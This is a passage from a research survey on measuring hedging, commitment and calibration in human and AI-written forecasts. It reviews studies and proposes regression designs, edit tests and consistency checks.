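Models were poor at finding the claims. Of ten models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, none had a precision above 18%. Google's Gemma 4 31B found 83% of the claims that people had marked, but only 16% of the passages it picked out matched a marked claim. Part of the mismatch arose because the models were told to include different kinds of statement from those people had marked. The filings were also very long, averaging around 208,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Essays about AI are far shorter, so models should do better on them, but a person still needs to check the list of claims before anyone calculates a share.

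### Cheap talk in climate reports

Research on company climate reports has its own measure of vagueness. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, define

Cheap talk index = non-specific climate commitments / all climate commitments

The index is the share of a report's commitments that are vague, so a report with 20 commitments, 12 of them vague, scores 0.6. The researchers used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate texts, to calculate it for 14,584 annual reports by large companies from 2010 to 2020. The index is roughly the reverse of the resolvable share and has the same weakness, since one vague commitment out of two gives the same score as 50 out of 100.

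"Specific" is also a looser standard than "resolvable". *Climate-Eval* (2025) quotes a definition from earlier work by Bingler's team, under which a passage is specific if it contains "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". Only the targets have to concern the future, so a company can meet the definition by describing the solar panels it installed last year, without predicting anything. Similarly, a forecast full of statistics about today's AI models can look precise but contain no predictions.

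*Discourse vs emissions* (2025) scores commitments and specificity separately. It reports explicit climate commitments at 86.5% of firms and specific disclosures at 77.6%. The two do not always occur together, since 42.9% of the firms with no explicit commitment still gave specific disclosures.

Bingler and colleagues conclude that companies with more vague language, or "cheap talk", increase their emissions more, but their regressions support this only for 2017 to 2020, and mainly for total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers. They found no significant link over the whole period from 2010. They also found more cheap talk at companies with more negative environmental news. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of the field, interprets such results as a hint that companies use climate disclosures to repair their image.

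Even a strong link between climate talk and emissions wouldn't show that a company had broken a promise. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) warns that frequent climate talk combined with rising emissions does not measure how far a company is from fulfilling a specific promise. Similarly, a vague forecaster might have excellent judgement, but nobody can check it because the forecasts are vague.

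### Asking for commitment with a prediction card

A model may write vaguely because nobody asked it to be precise. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, studied models that propose changes to machine-learning experiments and explain why the changes should help. They counted how many of six slots on a "prediction card" each explanation filled. The right-hand column here is an invented card for a forecast about bookkeepers:

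| Slot | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | Employment of bookkeepers falls |
| Number or range | By 30% to 45% between 2025 and the end of 2030 |
| Intermediate sign to watch for | Job adverts for bookkeepers halve by the end of 2028 |
| Where the effect should appear | Firms that already keep their accounts online |
| What would refute the claim | A fall of less than 30% |
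| What would happen otherwise | If AI agents can't close monthly accounts reliably, employment falls by less than 10% |

In the first experiment, 59 of 60 proposals filled all six slots when the model had to complete the card, compared with none of 60 ordinary proposals. The comparison wasn't equal, because a program had to extract the slots from the ordinary proposals, whereas the model filled them in directly when completing the card.

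A later experiment used free text and the same extraction method for both groups. Complete cards rose from 1 in 144 to 20 in 144 when the prompt asked for the extra details. Notes with a number or range rose from 8 to 31, and notes with a refuting result from 27 to 46. About as many notes gave a direction in each group (62 and 60). The extraction program returned a valid response for only 87 of the 144 notes in the group asked for the details, so the true number of complete cards there could be higher.

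More commitment didn't bring a confirmed gain in accuracy. In the first experiment, the model was right about the direction 59.6% of the time in ordinary proposals that gave a direction and 57.6% on cards. Almost every prediction was that the change would help, and always predicting this would have scored about as well. The cards' ranges, which should have contained 80% of the outcomes, contained 56%.

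Ning and colleagues also gave the cards to a model that forecast the experiments' results. In tests on chemical data, the cards reduced the average gap between two forecasts of the same result by 64.5%. But cards written for a different run reduced it by 59.1%, and the average error hardly changed in either case. In the later experiment, the forecaster's ranges were 21% wider with cards but contained slightly fewer of the outcomes (49.3%, against 51.4% without them).

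A card can get a model to state what would prove it wrong, but filling it in doesn't give the model new information about the world. For essays about AI, it would be worth measuring commitment both with and without a card. If a model writes vague essays but completes cards easily, the vagueness comes at least partly from the essay prompt.

### Who believes what

Computational linguists had been labelling writers' commitment for years before these studies, but they used the term to mean how firmly a writer presents an event as real. *FactBank 1.0*, a collection of news reports annotated by Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky, labels events as certain, probable, possible or underspecified, and as having happened or not, separately for each source in the text. In passage A's second sentence, significant job losses are possible according to some experts but underspecified for the writer. Annotators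 agreed well on these labels, with a kappa of 0.81.

In committed-belief annotation, a related scheme that Diab and colleagues described in 2009, annotators mark whether the writer firmly believes a statement, believes it only weakly, or is expressing something other than a belief, such as a wish. A 2016 task at EVALITA, a campaign that tests language software for Italian, added a label for whether an event is past or present, future, or unclear. That label would help with the second step of the coding procedure.

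Writers can also commit to a claim without asserting it. In *The CommitmentBank* (2019), de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser collected 1,200 short texts that end with a clause inside a question, a negation, a conditional or a phrase with a modal verb such as "may", to study when readers think the writer believes that clause anyway. In the invented example "Congress may not realise that most bookkeepers will lose their jobs", "may not" applies to what Congress realises, and most readers would conclude that the writer expects the job losses. A coder who looked only at main clauses would miss that prediction.

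These schemes can show whose prediction a sentence contains and how firmly that person believes it, but not whether the prediction can be checked. "AI will change everything" would get the label for greatest certainty, even though nobody could check it.

#### Predictions in tweets

Swamy, Ritter and de Marneffe (2017), in *i have a feeling trump will win*, used such labels to extract predictions from tweets about elections, sporting events and prizes. Seven people labelled each of 3,543 tweets, rating on one scale whether the author believed a contender would win and on another whether the author wanted the contender to win. A tone score would mix belief with desire, even though a tweet like "I really want Leonardo to win" expresses a desire without making a prediction.

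The researchers trained a classifier on the belief labels. At the setting they chose, 80.1% of the tweets it marked as predicting a win really did so, and it found 44.3% of all such tweets. They then scored each contender:

Score = (tweets predicting this contender + 1) / (tweets predicting any contender + 2)

For the 2014 Oscar for best actress, 73 tweets predicted Cate Blanchett and 46 predicted someone else, so her score was 74/121, or 0.61. The contender with the highest score became the forecast winner.

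For the Oscars, this method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.6, compared with 63.5 for counting positive tweets and 69.0 for counting all tweets about a contender. Swamy and colleagues report that their method beat both alternatives on nine of ten types of event, but their results show eight clear wins and two ties. The method tied with both alternatives on tennis, and with the count of all tweets on the football World Cup. Some of the wins also rest on very few predictions, such as four for the rugby World Cup.

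This is good evidence that separating belief from desire is useful. But the classifier's task was easy in one respect because the researchers' search terms had already specified the event and the period, so an author only had to express a belief about who would win. In an essay about AI, the writer also has to define the event, and passages like A usually fail at that step. The classifier also did worse on some unfamiliar subjects. Its F1 score on tweets about Indian elections fell from 60.3 to 39.0 when the training data contained no tweets about them.

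### Some say, others say

A two-sided statement gives opposing views on a question, as in "Some experts expect mass layoffs, while others disagree." It may report a real dispute or let the writer avoid a judgement. None of the studies above tested a way to distinguish these two uses in forecasts, but FactBank's practice of labelling each source separately suggests one.

A program can first search for patterns such as "some ... others", "critics argue" and "on the other hand". An LLM judge can look for cases where the two sides are in different sentences. For each passage, the judge or a human coder then records the disputed question, who holds each view, how many people hold it, their reasons, and the writer's own conclusion. These invented examples differ in what they supply:

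| Passage | Shares | Reasons | Writer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some economists expect bookkeeping jobs to disappear, while others disagree. | No | No | No |
| Of 200 economists surveyed, 60% expect employment of bookkeepers to fall by 30% before 2031. | Yes | No | No |
| Economists who expect a large fall cite cheaper software. Those who don't cite new audit rules. | No | Yes | No |
| Economists are split 60 to 40 on a 30% fall before 2031. We put it at 70%, because software prices are falling faster than the survey assumed. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

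A useful test is to reverse the split in expert opinion and check whether each passage is still true. The second passage would become false, but the first would be true whether 99% of economists or only 1% expected the jobs to disappear, so it rules out almost nothing about the dispute. Instead of stating only that "experts disagree", a forecast could show readers how deep the disagreement is by reporting the spread of answers in the survey of AI researchers that Kauk used.

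Accurately reporting a survey doesn't commit the writer to a prediction. Anyone can check the 60% today, and it will remain correct whatever happens to bookkeepers, so it should count as information about the dispute and not as a resolvable claim about the future. Only the last passage in the table adds such a claim. A writer who sets out both sides and then says "50%" has also made a judgement that someone can score, whereas "it could go either way" can't be scored, although it might seem to mean the same thing.

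Leaving out a judgement isn't evasive if the user asked for a summary of the debate, so a fair comparison needs prompts that explicitly ask for a forecast. Coders should also compare the passage with any expert survey it could have cited, because "some say, others say" misleads readers most when nearly all the experts are on one side.

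## Whether the scores track forecasting accuracy

Suppose Anna and Ben each call 100 events "likely", and readers take the word to mean 70%. Seventy of Anna's events happen, but only 45 of Ben's do. Anna is calibrated and Ben is 25 points overconfident, with Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.31. Their hedge rates are identical, and a judge that scores how confident they sound would give them the same score.

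A wording score therefore can't show miscalibration until someone compares the text with outcomes. The result depends on the probability assigned to each word. If readers take "likely" to mean 60%, Ben is only 15 points overconfident and Anna is 10 points underconfident. The comparison also needs many events, because with ten instead of 100, a perfectly calibrated writer who gave each a 70% chance would see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time.

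If heavily and lightly hedged forecasts tend to differ in accuracy, readers could use the hedges to decide how far to trust a forecast before they know the outcome. Most of the evidence on this comes from human forecasters.

### Good forecasters hedge more

Zong and colleagues ran the main direct test in 2020. Users of Good Judgment Open give a probability and can add a written justification. The researchers collected 55,099 justified forecasts by 2,284 people on yes-or-no questions. They ranked people by how their Brier scores compared with other users' on the same questions, so nobody could rank highly just by picking easy questions. Then they compared the writing of the best 500 forecasters with that of the worst 500.

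The best forecasters made more statements expressing uncertainty, which the researchers identified with a neural network trained on the Wikipedia sentences from the 2010 CoNLL competition. They also used more words from the "tentative" list in LIWC, a set of word lists for psychological research. Their writing was less emotional, as measured by absolute SO-CAL scores, and longer, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47.

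In a separate model that classified forecasters by their phrases, "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely" predicted good forecasters, while "it will be" and "there will be" predicted bad ones. This pattern may not hold for forecasts that state their own probabilities, because it was learned from justifications on Good Judgment Open, where users enter their odds in a separate box. Passage B, the invented forecast with percentages in brackets, uses "will" in every sentence, so it might look like the work of a bad forecaster even though it states its odds in the text.

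The paper's main comparison reports which differences are statistically significant but not how large they are. The paper also gives no accuracy figure for the uncertainty detector on forecasts. The classifier results are easier to interpret. Using only the text, the classifiers distinguished the best 500 from the worst 500 with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Accurate forecasts hedge less

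The same paper found the opposite pattern in finance. Zong and colleagues collected notes in which 19 analysts forecast companies' earnings per share, and calculated

Forecast error = |estimate − actual earnings| / |actual earnings|

They then adjusted each error for the analyst's own average and spread, so a note counted as accurate if its error was low for that analyst. The 4,000 most accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements than the 4,000 least accurate.

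This suggests that analysts hedge more when they are about to be wrong, which is what a reader would want. But the researchers pooled the notes of all 19 analysts rather than testing each analyst separately. They adjusted the errors for differences between analysts but didn't do the same for the hedging, so personal style could have affected the result.

The error formula is another possible cause. Missing by $0.50 is an error of 10% if the company earned $5.00 a share, but 100% if it earned $0.50. In one case, an analyst forecast $1.63 for a company that lost a cent per share, an error of 16,400%. Analysts probably hedge more about companies in trouble, and those companies often have earnings close to zero, so the formula turns small misses into large percentage errors. The least accurate notes also contained more negative words, which fits this explanation.

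### How both results can hold

Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled forecasters hedge more in general, but that each person hedges less when they have good reason to be sure. These invented figures show how that could work:

| Forecaster | Questions | Sentences hedged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Easy | 30% | 0.08 |
| Carla | Hard | 50% | 0.20 |
| Dev | Easy | 10% | 0.18 |
| Dev | Hard | 30% | 0.32 |

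Carla hedges twice as much as Dev on average (40% against 20%) and has a much better Brier score (0.14 against 0.25). Yet both do worse on questions where they hedge more. Someone who ignored the names and correlated the four hedge rates with the four Brier scores would get 0.08 and might conclude that hedging is unrelated to accuracy.

To check their explanation, the researchers compared the analysts with one another. Those who hedged more tended to have smaller average errors (rank correlation −0.24), which is consistent with the explanation. But with 19 analysts, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in three. The two datasets also differ in subject, type of forecast and measure of accuracy, so hedging might mean something different in finance.

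#### Comparing models and comparing one model's forecasts

The distinction matters for chat models because someone choosing between them wants to know whether the model that hedges more forecasts better, while someone reading one model's essay wants to know whether its hedged claims are less reliable than its unhedged ones. A study's answer to one question may be wrong for the other.

Comparisons between models are especially hard to interpret. A developer can make a model hedge more in every answer by changing its training or system prompt, without improving its forecasts. The sample is also small, because ten models provide only ten average hedge rates, even if each writes thousands of forecasts. With ten data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

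A single model's general style stays roughly the same, so changes in its hedging are more likely to reflect the question. They could still reflect the conventions of a subject. For example, a model may have learned to hedge all medical claims, including those that are very likely to be true.

### A larger test on human forecasts

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. The researchers combined the scores into one number and compared it with accuracy, both for individual forecasts and for forecasters. They did the same with older methods, which mostly count words.

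For individual forecasts, they measured accuracy against the crowd:

Accuracy = (crowd's probability − outcome)² − (forecaster's probability − outcome)²

If the crowd said 60%, the forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the crowd's squared error is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the difference is 0.12. A positive difference means the forecaster did better than the crowd. For forecasters, the researchers averaged a similar measure over a season.

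| Method | Correlation with accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with accuracy of a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's scores for 60 patterns | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The correlations for forecasters are higher partly because averaging reduces the effect of luck. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, and then a good forecast gets a bad score.

The older methods included a newer version of the LIWC word lists that Zong and colleagues used. No single feature from these methods correlated above 0.03 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. Counting the tentative words in a rationale therefore barely helps predict whether that forecast will beat the crowd, at least when people write the rationales.

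GPT-4o's labels for confidence were more informative. "Extreme confidence" was associated with lower accuracy across both forecasts and forecasters. "Wallowing in uncertainty" was associated with slightly higher accuracy across forecasters (a correlation of 0.12), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Both results fit the finding from Good Judgment Open that better forecasters express more doubt. The result for extreme confidence fits less well with the finding from finance, where the more accurate notes were less hedged.

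Confident language sometimes counted in a forecast's favour, as a pattern called "inevitable or impossible" did in the combined score for individual forecasts. Some outcomes are close to certain and a forecaster is right to say so, but a word list can't be used to separate justified confidence from bluster.

GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of the events, which happened long before it was trained. It could then have labelled forecasts as showing "extreme confidence" mainly when they had turned out to be wrong. Karvetski and colleagues addressed this by applying the combined score to a separate set of forecasts from after the training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so hindsight can't explain most of the result.

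The score was better at identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by score, average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, and then barely changed. A similar score for chat models might help readers discard the worst forecasts, but it probably wouldn't identify the best.

### Calibration and discrimination

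Discrimination means being more confident in the claims that turn out to be true. The forecaster in the first section who gave a 30% chance of rain every day was calibrated but had no discrimination. Hedging every claim equally can likewise improve calibration without helping the reader tell which claims are more likely to be true.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the claims into bins by stated confidence and calculate

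ECE = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × |average confidence in bin − share of bin that came true|

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 60 come true. The table shows four ways it could word them, with the number a reader would take from each wording:

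| Wording | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flat (95%) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| "Probably" on all of them (60%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| "Very likely" (80%) on 50, of which 40 come true, and "perhaps" (40%) on 50, of which 20 come true | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Flat (95%) on those same 40-in-50 predictions, and "very likely" (80%) on the others | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Putting "probably" on every prediction removes the calibration error and greatly improves the Brier score, but it doesn't help a reader tell which predictions to rely on. The wording in the last row is far too confident, but it separates safer predictions from riskier ones just as well as the perfectly calibrated version above it.

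The same thing happens with real forecasts. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 give probabilities for 1,614 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. All the questions resolved after the model's training data ended. The model was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.104. Platt scaling, which passes every probability through the same S-shaped curve, lowered the ECE to 0.034 and improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The AUC stayed at 0.723 because the curve keeps the probabilities in the same order.

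A correction of this kind may not work on other questions. When the researchers applied the curve they had fitted for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to questions from a third site, Kalshi, the model's ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.148. An instruction to "hedge more" could likewise make a model less overconfident on one subject but underconfident on another.

### Are hedged answers more often wrong?

In the largest test on models, Tao and colleagues gave 80 of them the difficult exam questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They compared their judge's scores for the wording of the answers with two other signs of confidence, the answering model's rating of its own confidence and a measure based on the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them.

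The wording did best, averaging roughly 10% better than the next best method on both ECE and AUC across all 80 models. Models' hedged answers were therefore more often wrong, and hedges predicted errors better than the models' own numbers did.

Some of this advantage probably didn't come from hedges. The researchers noticed that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of uncertainty. The judge tended to give these answers low confidence, and many of them were wrong, so the small models got good AUC scores without expressing their doubts well.

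The judge may also have recognised wrong answers, since it saw the questions and was one of the more accurate models on this benchmark. If it gave the same hedge a lower score when the answer was false, as models did in the experiments by Belem and colleagues, its scores would partly reflect its knowledge of law or physics. The answer to a question about 2030 is not yet known, so this part of the advantage would disappear.

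The wording was a better guide to accuracy in mathematics, biology, health and physics, where its AUC was over 10% higher than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Forecasts about AI and society may be closer to the second group. Across models, ECE and AUC were almost unrelated when the researchers measured confidence from wording, so a model with well-calibrated hedges doesn't necessarily hedge more when it's wrong.

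#### The missing test on forecasts

Searches turned up no 2026 study that compares the wording of model-written forecast rationales with the forecasts' Brier scores. Recent benchmarks score other things. *WorldReasoner* (2026), for example, uses 345 resolved questions to score agents on accuracy, source quality and whether they identified the key events.

Dai and colleagues come closest. They trained a small language model to correct other models' forecasts. It normally reads the question and the stated probability, but in one experiment it also read the rationale:

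| Forecasting model | Brier score without rationale | With rationale | AUC without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.744 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.679 | 0.682 |

The rationale made almost no difference. This is some evidence that the text around a forecast, including its hedges, adds little once the reader has the number. But the correcting model had only about a billion parameters, and a larger one might have learned more from the text. The result also isn't evidence about essays that state no probabilities, where the reader has only the wording.

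In the same study, models were asked how confident they were in their own forecasts, but their answers poorly predicted the size of the errors. How much a model's probability varied over repeated answers was a better predictor, although it did not distinguish well among the least certain forecasts. Hedges that faithfully reflected this variation might therefore help predict accuracy, while those based on the model's stated confidence would help little.

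### Choosing words for known numbers

A model's wording can mislead readers either because its estimate is wrong or because it picks the wrong words for a good estimate. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the choice of words separately by supplying the numbers. They gave nine models sets of 100 invented estimates of a risk, such as the chance of a flood. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was.

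The paper unusually uses "calibration" to mean that a model chooses stronger phrases for higher numbers, and it doesn't compare forecasts with outcomes. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its phrases were also close to published expert definitions, with an average error of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models were small and did much worse. So if GPT-5.4 calls too many events "likely" in its forecasts, the cause is more plausibly its probability estimates than its choice of words, at least when it chooses from a fixed list.

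On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that even the best models lack reliable words for uncertainty, but the test doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

One reason is that the sets of estimates were all narrow, with standard deviations of no more than about 7 percentage points. "Completely uncertain" would be a poor description of such estimates, yet the score penalises a model for leaving phrases unused. The researchers acknowledge that this may count against models that deliberately avoid extreme language. The penalty is also large enough to distort the scale. By the paper's formula, picking at random from all seven phrases would score about 0.5, higher than any model's score for uncertainty.

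Models rarely adjusted their wording to differences in precision that the test treated as important. The phrase "somewhat uncertain" in a forecast may therefore give little information about how precise the underlying estimate is. A fairer test would include some estimates that range from 5% to 95%.

### FutureSearch's underconfident forecasts

Overconfidence is the usual complaint about models, but FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, has published examples of what it considers the opposite. In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, a company blog post by Dan Schwarz (2026), they come from BTF-2, the company's own benchmark. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, and the post describes four:

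| Event | Agent's probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.3 million ballots in New York's 2025 mayoral election | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| The UN Security Council adopts a ceasefire resolution by 31 December | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| The US or Venezuelan government confirms direct contact by 31 December | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The Argentine peso falls by at least 8% by the end of the year | 85% | No | 0.72 |

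New York is the clearest case. The agent noted that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives about 1.34 million, just over the threshold. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and settled on a forecast of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

Schwarz argues that the agent worked out the right answer and then backed away from it. That is a fair description of the New York forecast, although an estimate only 3% above the threshold hardly justified great confidence. The other cases support the argument less well. In the peso forecast, the agent gave too high a probability to a fall that didn't happen. That probability matched its analysis, which was lopsided, with seven paragraphs for the fall and one bullet point against it.

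The examples can't show that the agent is underconfident in general. The experts chose them from its worst forecasts, and any forecaster's worst forecasts include low probabilities for events that happened. Schwarz calls the examples rare. The post gives neither the total number of questions nor an overall calibration figure. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) lists BTF-2 among the benchmarks that measure calibration, so such a figure may exist elsewhere.

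"Underconfident" is also a confusing word for them. In the usual sense, an underconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 50%. An agent that gives 8% to something that happens was too confident that it wouldn't. Schwarz compares the agent to forecasters who follow the adage that "things don't happen", which would be a bias towards low probabilities. These patterns look different across a full set of forecasts (the figures are invented):

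| Stated probability | Happen if underconfident | Happen if biased towards "no" | Happen if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Three surprising events at low probabilities can't show whether a forecaster is overconfident or biased towards "no", because either would make events forecast at 20% happen more than 20% of the time. Only the forecasts at 80% can distinguish the two.

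The New York case shows a gap between a rationale and its probability, which may be worth measuring. In the study by Karvetski and colleagues, agreement between the forecast and the rationale had the largest positive weight in the combined score, both for forecasts and for forecasters. A researcher could remove the final probability from a model's rationale, ask several judges what probability the argument supports, and compare their average with the model's probability. The researcher could then check which of the two was usually closer to the outcomes.

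### A regression to test a wording score

To find out whether hedging predicts errors in model-written forecasts, a researcher would need several models to answer the same resolved questions, each with a probability and a written rationale. The analysis could then use this regression:

Squared error = a + b × (H − M) + c × M + d × p(1 − p) + e × D + f × log(L) + noise

H is the hedge rate of the rationale, and M is the average hedge rate of the model that wrote it. p is the stated probability, D is the difficulty of the question and L is the length of the text. The regression estimates a to f from the data. Any other wording score, such as a judge's rating of decisiveness, could replace the hedge rate.

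Splitting the hedge rate into H − M and M separates the two comparisons. A positive b means that a model's forecasts are worse when it hedges more than usual, and a negative c means that models that hedge more in general forecast better. Carla and Dev's figures would give a positive b and a negative c.

The regression has to include the stated probability because even a calibrated forecast has a large expected error near 50%. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Models probably hedge more near 50%, so without this control, hedging would seem to predict errors that the stated probability already predicts.

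For difficulty (D), the researcher could use the average squared error of the other models on the same question. With this control, b covers only what hedges reveal beyond difficulty. Hedging exactly when questions are hard helps readers, but controlling for difficulty would hide that benefit, so it makes sense to report the regression results both with and without D.

The analysis needs to control for length because length is related to both hedging and skill. On Good Judgment Open, the best forecasters wrote longer justifications. Readers also rated longer rationales as more useful in part of the tournament studied by Karvetski and colleagues. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

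This regression can show whether hedged forecasts are less accurate but not whether they are overconfident. For that, the researcher can predict the outcome itself:

Log-odds that the event happens = α + (β + γ × H) × log-odds of p

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For forecasts without hedges, perfect calibration means α is 0 and β is 1. A β below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. For example, if β is 0.5 and α is 0, events the model puts at 90% happen only 75% of the time. A positive γ would mean that this overconfidence shrinks as the hedge rate rises, so the number in a hedged forecast would be more trustworthy than the same number in an unhedged one. This regression can also include the controls for difficulty and length. With or without them, it can't show whether a model favours good outcomes, which requires the signed errors described earlier.

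Weaker correlations take more forecasts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, the figure for GPT-4o's scores on human rationales, a study needs about 220 independent forecasts. For a correlation of 0.03, the highest for any single older feature, it needs about 8,700. The 345 questions in *WorldReasoner* would be enough for a good judge-based score but far too few for a hedge count. Having ten models answer each question wouldn't solve this, because the accuracy of all ten answers depends on the same outcome.

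## Checking the measures on forecasts that have not resolved

Most forecasts about advanced AI won't resolve for years. Nobody can give Passage B, the invented forecast with percentages, a Brier score before 2031, and many essays about AI cover much later dates. A researcher could test the same model on questions that have already resolved, but a model calibrated on elections and share prices may still be badly wrong about AI.

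Before the outcomes are known, a researcher can edit a forecast's text to see which scores change, test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, grade the claims that resolve first, and compare the text with human forecasts of the same kind. None of these checks measures calibration on the long-term claims, but each can reveal a bad measure or forecast early.

### Changing one thing at a time

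A controlled edit changes only one property of a text. A hedging score should fall when someone removes the hedges and stay the same when someone rewrites only the ending. Before making the edit, the researcher should write down which scores it should change.

Here are three edits to Passage A, the invented forecast about office work:

- **Hedges removed.** "May" and "could" become "will", and "It is likely that regulation will struggle to keep pace" becomes "Regulation will struggle to keep pace".
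- **Ending replaced.** The last sentence becomes "Still, without careful choices, society can build a future that harms everyone."
- **Checkable claim added.** The sentence about regulation becomes "Congress will likely pass no law on AI-related layoffs before 2030."

The scores below use the narrow list of hedges and the simple count of positive and negative words from earlier sections. Lift is the tone of the last sentence minus the average tone of the other sentences.

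| Version of passage A | Hedges per 1,000 words | Lift | Resolvable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Hedges removed | 0 | 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Ending replaced | 71 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Checkable claim added | 70 | 3 | 1 of 4 |

The hedge count works well. It falls to zero when the hedges are removed and barely changes otherwise. The slight drop in the last row comes from one extra word.

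The lift does badly on the new ending. The ending is bleak, but its lift is still positive because the word list counts "careful" as a good word even when it follows "without". This problem did not show up in the original passage.

Removing hedges adds a little commitment to a forecast, because a sentence with "will" rules out more than the same sentence with "may". The count of resolvable claims is too coarse to detect the difference. Decisiveness should rise too, so a researcher shouldn't treat that rise as a fault.

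LLM judges need one more step because their scores can change from run to run. The researcher can add a placebo edit that should not affect the scores, such as replacing "AI agents" with "AI systems", and measure how much they change. A real edit should change its target score by much more than the placebo does, and the other scores by no more than the placebo does. If a language model makes the edits, a person should check them, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that models asked to revise an essay also tend to make it more emotional.

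These tests show whether a measure responds to the right feature of the text, but not whether that feature is justified. For example, Passage A without its hedges scores zero for hedging whether or not its forecast about AI agents comes true.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Before anyone knows the outcomes, researchers can check whether a model's probabilities contradict each other. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win, at least one of the numbers is too high. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes ten tests of this kind and reports results for eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

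Three of the tests can be applied to the first two predictions in Passage B. Call the first event A (AI agents do most of the bookkeeping at large US firms, 75%) and the second B (employment of bookkeepers falls by at least 30%, 60%). The model's other answers here are invented:

| Test | Rule | Model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 75% and 25% | Pass |
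| And | P(A and B) lies between 35% and 60% | 40% | Pass |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 75% × 70% = 52.5%, but the model gave 40% | Fail |

The "and" test accepts any probability from 35% to 60%. The upper limit is 60% because both events together can't be more likely than the less likely one. The lower limit is 35% because 75% and 60% add up to 35 points more than 100%. The conditional test accepts only one answer, so it catches a contradiction that the "and" test misses.

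To measure the size of a contradiction, the researchers calculated how much profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. In the election example, a bettor could sell a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. The actual metric uses a market whose prices move as people bet. For an event with stated probability p and its negation with stated probability q, it works out as

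Violation = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation score about 0.01 on the metric, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057 because the metric penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0% and 100%. By this threshold, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation test on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions written from news articles.

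All these questions had resolved, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. On the conditional test, models with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation test predicted accuracy much less reliably. Its correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models with larger violations tended to forecast somewhat better.

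Part of the explanation may be that some tests are too easy to pass with no knowledge. By the paper's formulas, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten, including negation. This forecaster fails the conditional test because 50% × 50% is 25%, rather than the 50% the forecaster answers. On the news questions, the three tests this forecaster fails had the highest correlations with accuracy when the researchers used the betting metric.

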